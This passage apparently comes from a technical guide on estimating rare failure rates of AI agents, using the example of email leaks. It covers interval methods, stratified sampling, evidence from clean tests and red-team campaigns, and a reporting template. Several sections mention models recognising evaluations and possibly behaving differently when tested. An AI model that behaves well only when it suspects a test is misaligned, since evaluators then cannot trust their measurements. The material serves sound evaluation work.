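5. Change the clues that suggest a test, such as fictional addresses or implausible tasks, and see whether the failure rate changes at either level.
6. Keep at least one cheap test out of training. If the failure rate falls on the tests used in training but not on this one, the developer has probably fixed the tests' results more than the behaviour.
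7. Repeat the comparison after any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the judge. If the users have changed, draw new scenarios as well.

The evaluator should decide in advance when to drop a cheap level from the estimate. One sensible reason is that the squared correlation between cheap and expensive results is below the break-even point, which is about 0.04 when a cheap run costs a hundredth as much as an expensive one. Other reasons are that the cheap test finds no failures while the expensive one still does, that it misses every failure of an important type, or that the developer has trained the model on it. Dropping a level because its result looks too high or too low will bias the estimate.

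A dropped level may still be useful for finding scenarios to test. But if the model recognises the expensive test too, the evaluator may have to withhold the result. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Similarly, Anthropic chose not to publish the full results of its tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. According to the system card, quoted in Willison (2025), the tests were many variants of only three scenarios, and the model showed clear signs of recognising all three.

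## Reporting the rate and judging a clean result

An evaluator who publishes a failure rate has to say how far the true rate might be from it. For rare failures, the usual confidence interval is often much too narrow, and a test with no failures supports a weaker claim than many readers expect.

### Intervals for a handful of failures

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the normal approximation, which assumes that estimates from repeated tests would follow a bell curve around the true rate. This assumption is reasonable when a sample contains dozens of failures. When it contains none, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point.

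Suppose the email agent leaks once in 1,000 tasks, and an expert labels 1,000 random transcripts without error. The table compares 95% intervals from five methods. Coverage is the share of repeated tests whose interval would contain the true rate.

| Interval | No failures | One failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 to 0 | −0.0010 to 0.0030 | 63% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0 to 0.0037 | 0.00003 to 0.0056 | 98% |
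| Wilson | 0 to 0.0038 | 0.0002 to 0.0056 | 92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.00003 to 0.0037 | 0.0002 to 0.0056 | 92% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0 to 0.0025 | 0.0001 to 0.0047 | 98% |

The normal interval does badly because 37% of such tests find no leak, and the interval then shrinks to a point at zero. The exact interval contains every rate that would give a count at least as extreme as the observed one at least a 2.5% chance. For a clean test, its upper limit is 0.0037, higher than the 3/n rule's 0.0030, because it allows a 2.5% error at each end instead of 5% at the upper end. The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate, so it never shrinks to a point. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate seems before the test. The uniform prior gives all rates equal weight, and the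 Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals because the exact interval is wider than necessary. In its simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time. But the true rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, so hardly any were as low as one in a thousand. For a safety claim, the exact interval seems the better choice because its coverage never falls below 95%. With 1,000 runs, the coverage of the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, drops to about 91% when the true rate is just above 0.0025.

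Bootstrap intervals don't help either, because they are computed by resampling the observed results, and resampling 1,000 clean runs produces only clean runs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against them for samples under 100, and Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum gives little protection when failures are rare, since 15 random transcripts will almost never contain a leak.

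### Severe undercoverage in fraud data

Directing labels to uncertain cases can make the normal approximation even less reliable. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pro-Active Inference* on 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. Each method received labels for 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560. The researchers repeated the sampling 1,000 times and counted how often the nominal 95% interval contained the true fraud rate.

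| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 92.1% |
| PPI with uniform sampling | 92.1% |
| Sequential active inference | 82.0% |
| Pro-active inference | 64.6% |
| Prediction-powered active testing | 63.4% |

Uniform sampling finds 5.6 frauds on average. About 8% of the time it finds two or fewer, and then the normal interval lies entirely below the true rate.

The last three methods use a model's uncertainty to choose transactions. The model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a fraud probability below 1%, so these methods were unlikely to select them. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without these frauds make both the estimate and its standard error too low. Mixing in uniform sampling doesn't guarantee a reliable interval, since all three methods already did so with a weight of one half. Wu and colleagues left the fraud data out of their efficiency comparisons because apparent savings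 mean little without adequate coverage.

### Intervals for stratified and weighted results

The exact interval works for a simple count. An evaluator can use it within one stratum, but not directly for a weighted total.

Bayesian intervals extend easily to strata. The evaluator draws a plausible failure rate for each stratum, multiplies it by the stratum's share of all transcripts and adds the results. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and takes the value that 95% of the totals fall below as the upper bound. Hofer, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply this method to PPI in *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference*. The normal interval for a proportion is usually too narrow for rare failures, although they call it conservative, meaning too wide.

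Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, tested normal and Bayesian intervals on a similar problem in legal research, that of using samples of retrieved and unretrieved documents to estimate what share of the relevant documents a search has found. In simulations where 0.3% to 11.5% of documents were relevant, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true share 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the Bayesian intervals.

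Betting intervals need neither a prior nor a bell curve, only known limits on each result. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* builds them from a series of imaginary bets. To test whether the failure rate could be m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that it is lower. Each result X, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(m − X),

where λ sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is m, the bets are fair, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. An evaluator can therefore exclude m at 95% confidence if the gambler reaches $20.

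The largest bet that avoids debt is λ = 1/(1 − m), which multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(1 − m) after each clean run. After n clean runs, the gambler has $20 when (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, and the m that solves this equation is the exact bound for a clean test. But with this bet, the gambler would lose everything after a single failure, so practical methods use smaller bets, which give a higher bound after a clean test.

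With weighted results, the bound depends on the largest possible weight, w, and is about 3w/n after n clean runs. If a tenth of the scenarios come from the natural distribution, so that no weight exceeds ten, 1,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.03. The 100 or so runs from the natural distribution would give the same bound alone. When outputs come from a more failure-prone copy of the model, w may be unknown, because a failure that the copy almost never produces can have a very large weight. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, when the copy rarely produced the original model's failures, weighted estimates were far below the direct count, or far above it if one of those failures happened to appear.

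Badithela and colleagues chose betting intervals for their robot trials because these are valid for any sample size. They warn that a control-variate interval can be too narrow because it uses an estimated variance where the formula requires an upper bound on the true variance. In one of their tests, the control-variate interval's coverage got worse as they added simulations.

*Sequential stratified inference for the mean* (Spertus, Sridhar and Stark, 2024) extends this approach to strata. To test an overall rate of 0.004, the evaluator checks the combinations of stratum rates that would produce it, and rejects 0.004 only if the data rule out all of them. The tests stay valid even if the evaluator uses the results so far to decide when to stop sampling, unlike an ordinary exact interval, which assumes a sample size fixed in advance.

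### Why a lower variance may not lower the bound

If the expert reads 1,000 transcripts in the two-phase study with the noisy judge, the allocation with the lowest variance is about 232 flagged and 768 unflagged transcripts. The estimate's standard error is then 0.0004, compared with 0.0010 for 1,000 transcripts chosen at random.

In a typical study, the expert finds 19 leaks among the flagged transcripts and none among the unflagged ones, so the estimate is 0.01089 × 19/232, or about 0.0009. In about one study in thirteen, the expert finds a leak among the unflagged transcripts. A single such leak adds 0.98911/768, or about 0.0013, which raises the estimate to about 0.0022.

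When the expert finds no leaks in the unflagged transcripts, the normal interval runs from 0.0005 to 0.0013, as if the evaluator knew that the judge missed nothing. But if 1 in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contained a leak, the overall rate would be 0.0019. In 46% of studies, the expert would still find no leaks in the 768 they read, and the interval would then almost always be below the true rate.

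If none of the 768 unflagged transcripts contains a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of about 0.0039 on the share of all tasks with missed leaks. A random sample of 1,000 with no failures would give an upper bound of 0.0030 on the whole failure rate. The two-phase study has a sixth of the variance, but its upper bound on undetected leaks is higher because only 768 of its labels come from the unflagged 99% of tasks.

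The flagged leaks raise the bound further. Adding separate 97.5% bounds for the two strata gives 0.0061. This is higher than necessary, since both rates are unlikely to be at their bounds at once. The Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives 0.0048.

The comparison with a clean random sample is a little unfair, because only 37% of random samples of 1,000 transcripts contain no leaks. One leak raises the exact upper bound to 0.0047, and two raise it to 0.0063. Over repeated studies, the upper bound averages about 0.0047 with random reading and 0.0050 with two-phase sampling, so the sixfold reduction in variance from two-phase sampling doesn't lower the average bound.

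The variance depends on how many leaks the judge misses, but the bound has to allow for the most leaks the judge could be missing. The same problem affects paired runs. If a cheap test and the expert agree on all of n random pairs, the cheap test could still be missing failures in up to 3/n of tasks, and more runs of the cheap test alone wouldn't lower that limit.

Separate evidence about the judge's sensitivity can lower the bound. If the judge catches 27 of 30 leaks collected elsewhere, its sensitivity is at least 73% at 97.5% confidence. The flagged leaks make up at most 0.00136 of all tasks at the same confidence, so the overall rate is at most 0.00136/0.73, or about 0.0019. This is less than half of 0.0048, but it assumes that the judge detects accidental leaks as often as the collected ones.

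Evaluators who report only the point estimate also have an incentive to read less. Webber noticed this in legal searches, where a smaller sample of unretrieved documents is less likely to include a relevant one. In the email example, reading 100 unflagged transcripts instead of 768 would cut the chance of finding a missed leak from 7% to 1%.

### When the prior decides the bound

With no failures in the data, a Bayesian bound can depend mostly on the prior. After 1,000 clean random runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0030 with a uniform prior and 0.0019 with a Jeffreys prior. If the evaluator also counts 9,000 clean runs of the agent's previous version, the uniform-prior bound drops to 0.0003, but nine tenths of the evidence then comes from a different model.

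Dividing the runs into strata can raise the upper bound even though the test results are the same. Suppose the 1,000 clean runs fall into ten equally common kinds of task, with 100 runs of each. If the evaluator gives every stratum a uniform prior, the upper bound rises from 0.0030 to about 0.015. With Jeffreys priors it is about 0.009. The uniform priors raise the bound because ten independent ones imply that the overall rate is probably close to one half before any testing. An evaluator should therefore report the bound under at least two priors, especially if many strata contain no failures.

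### The evidential ceiling of a clean test

Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds between an elevated failure rate and an acceptable one, within a fixed testing budget. If the elevated rate is p and the acceptable rate is rp, then n clean runs multiply the odds of the elevated rate by

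[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ ≈ exp(−np(1 − r)).

For AdvBench's 520 requests, with p = 0.001 and r = 0.5, the factor is 0.77. After a clean result, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the elevated one only from 50% to 43%. At p = 0.01, they would lower it to 7%.

At p = 0.001, a single failure in 520 requests would multiply the odds by 1.54, making it stronger evidence than a clean result. Above a rate of about 0.0013, the clean result is stronger evidence.

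The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose the two rates are equally likely beforehand and releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean result then has to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100, which takes 915 runs at p = 0.01, 9,204 at 0.001 and 92,097 at 0.0001. Kaur uses 100,000 runs as an illustrative feasible limit, so a clean test could not meet this standard for rates much below 0.0001.

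The calculation assumes roughly independent runs, a fixed scoring rule and a known limit on the number of runs. The result also depends heavily on r. If the elevated rate is 0.0001, 30,000 clean runs multiply the odds that the model has that rate by 0.22 when the acceptable rate is half as high, but by 0.07 when it is a tenth as high. Automatic tests can exceed 100,000 runs, but then the judge's errors limit the strength of the evidence.

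Kaur also audited eight evaluation suites. At a failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, and seven of the suites are that large. At 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 prompts, but the largest suite has only 2,100. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time. When comparing two models, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. With these suites, the chance ranges from 15% to 59%.

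The audit measures the suites' size but not their quality. Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, although one tests for excessive refusals and another consists of multiple-choice questions. Many suites also contain variations on a few templates, which makes them less informative than their size suggests. If prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the variance is 1.9 times as high, and AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones.

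### What a failed red-team campaign shows

Kaur's formula also covers adaptive red-teaming, in which people change their approach in response to the model. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, the factor is one ninth. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a failure rate of 0.001. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the factor is only two thirds. A high success rate is therefore not enough to make a red team's failure informative. A campaign counts as one trial, however many messages it contains, because each attempt builds on the last.

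These probabilities are illustrative, and measuring them requires campaigns against models whose risk is already known. Suppose ten campaigns succeed against a leaky model and ten fail against an acceptable one. Estimated directly from these results, q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 0, so one failed campaign against the new model would rule out elevated risk. But with 95% bounds on each, q₁ could be as low as 0.74 and q₀ as high as 0.26, so a failed campaign might multiply the odds of elevated risk by 0.35 rather than 0. Three independent failures would then multiply them by about 0.04.

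Even that may be too optimistic. A model that developers have deliberately made leaky is probably easier to break than one with a rare flaw, so q₁ may be lower for the latter. The two hypotheses also have to differ in something the red team can detect. Suppose two versions of the email agent have the same weakness, but ordinary requests trigger it once in 1,000 tasks in one version and once in 10,000 in the other. A skilled red team would break both, so its results would not show which leaks more often.

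### Allowing for differences from deployment

A bound on the failure rate in the sandbox applies only to the sandbox. As Kaur points out, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in deployment without an assumption linking the test to deployment, because the failures could occur in tasks that the test almost never includes.

An evaluator can state this assumption as a formula:

deployment bound = (1 − h) × M × U + h × z,

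where U is the upper bound from the expensive evaluation and M is the largest plausible ratio of the real failure rate to the tested one. The share of real tasks missing from the test is h, and z is the highest plausible failure rate on those tasks.

For the two-phase study, U is 0.0048. If the agent might recognise 60% of sandbox tasks as tests and never leak in those, M is 2.5. If the test also leaves out 1% of real tasks and up to a tenth of those could end in a leak, the bound is 0.0119 + 0.0010, or about 0.013. More runs would reduce only U.

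The evaluator also needs evidence for the value of M. Omitting the allowance is the same as setting M to 1, and OpenAI's replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 suggest that this is a strong assumption. Those forecasts were too low by more than a factor of two for five of 20 behaviours, although they involved a different kind of test.

### A reporting template

Readers can't recalculate a bound without the counts behind it. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. The counts must also use the same unit as the rate. According to Claude 2's model card, four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, so readers can't tell what share of its responses were harmful.

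The template below uses the two-phase study as an example and assumes the judge labeled 100,000 transcripts. The squared correlation of 0.08 is below 0.2, the level at which Arawjo considers a judge too poor for PPI, but two-phase sampling still lowers the variance.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | Staff email tasks, including attachments; the test leaves out 1% of real tasks |
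| Unit and failure | One task; the agent sends a confidential file or its text to an outsider without being asked |
| Standard | Expert review of sandbox transcripts |
| Costs | 100,000 sandbox runs; 1,000 expert labels at ten minutes each; 100,000 judge labels at a hundredth of the price of an expert label |
| Paired counts | 1,000 transcripts with both labels: 232 flagged and 768 unflagged, drawn at random within each stratum |
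| Failures by stratum | 19 flagged, 0 unflagged |
| Squared correlation | 0.08, or about 0.01 if missed leaks are as common as the 95% bound allows |
| Estimated failure rate | 0.0009 |
| Interval method | Bayesian, 95% upper bound: 0.0048 with uniform priors, 0.0034 with Jeffreys priors |
| Stopping rule | Sample sizes fixed before the expert began reading |
| Bound for deployment | 0.013, with M = 2.5, h = 1% and z = 10% |
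| Untested assumptions | The expert recognises every leak; the agent recognises no more than 60% of sandbox tasks as tests; no more than a tenth of the missing tasks end in a leak; staff keep using the agent in the same way |
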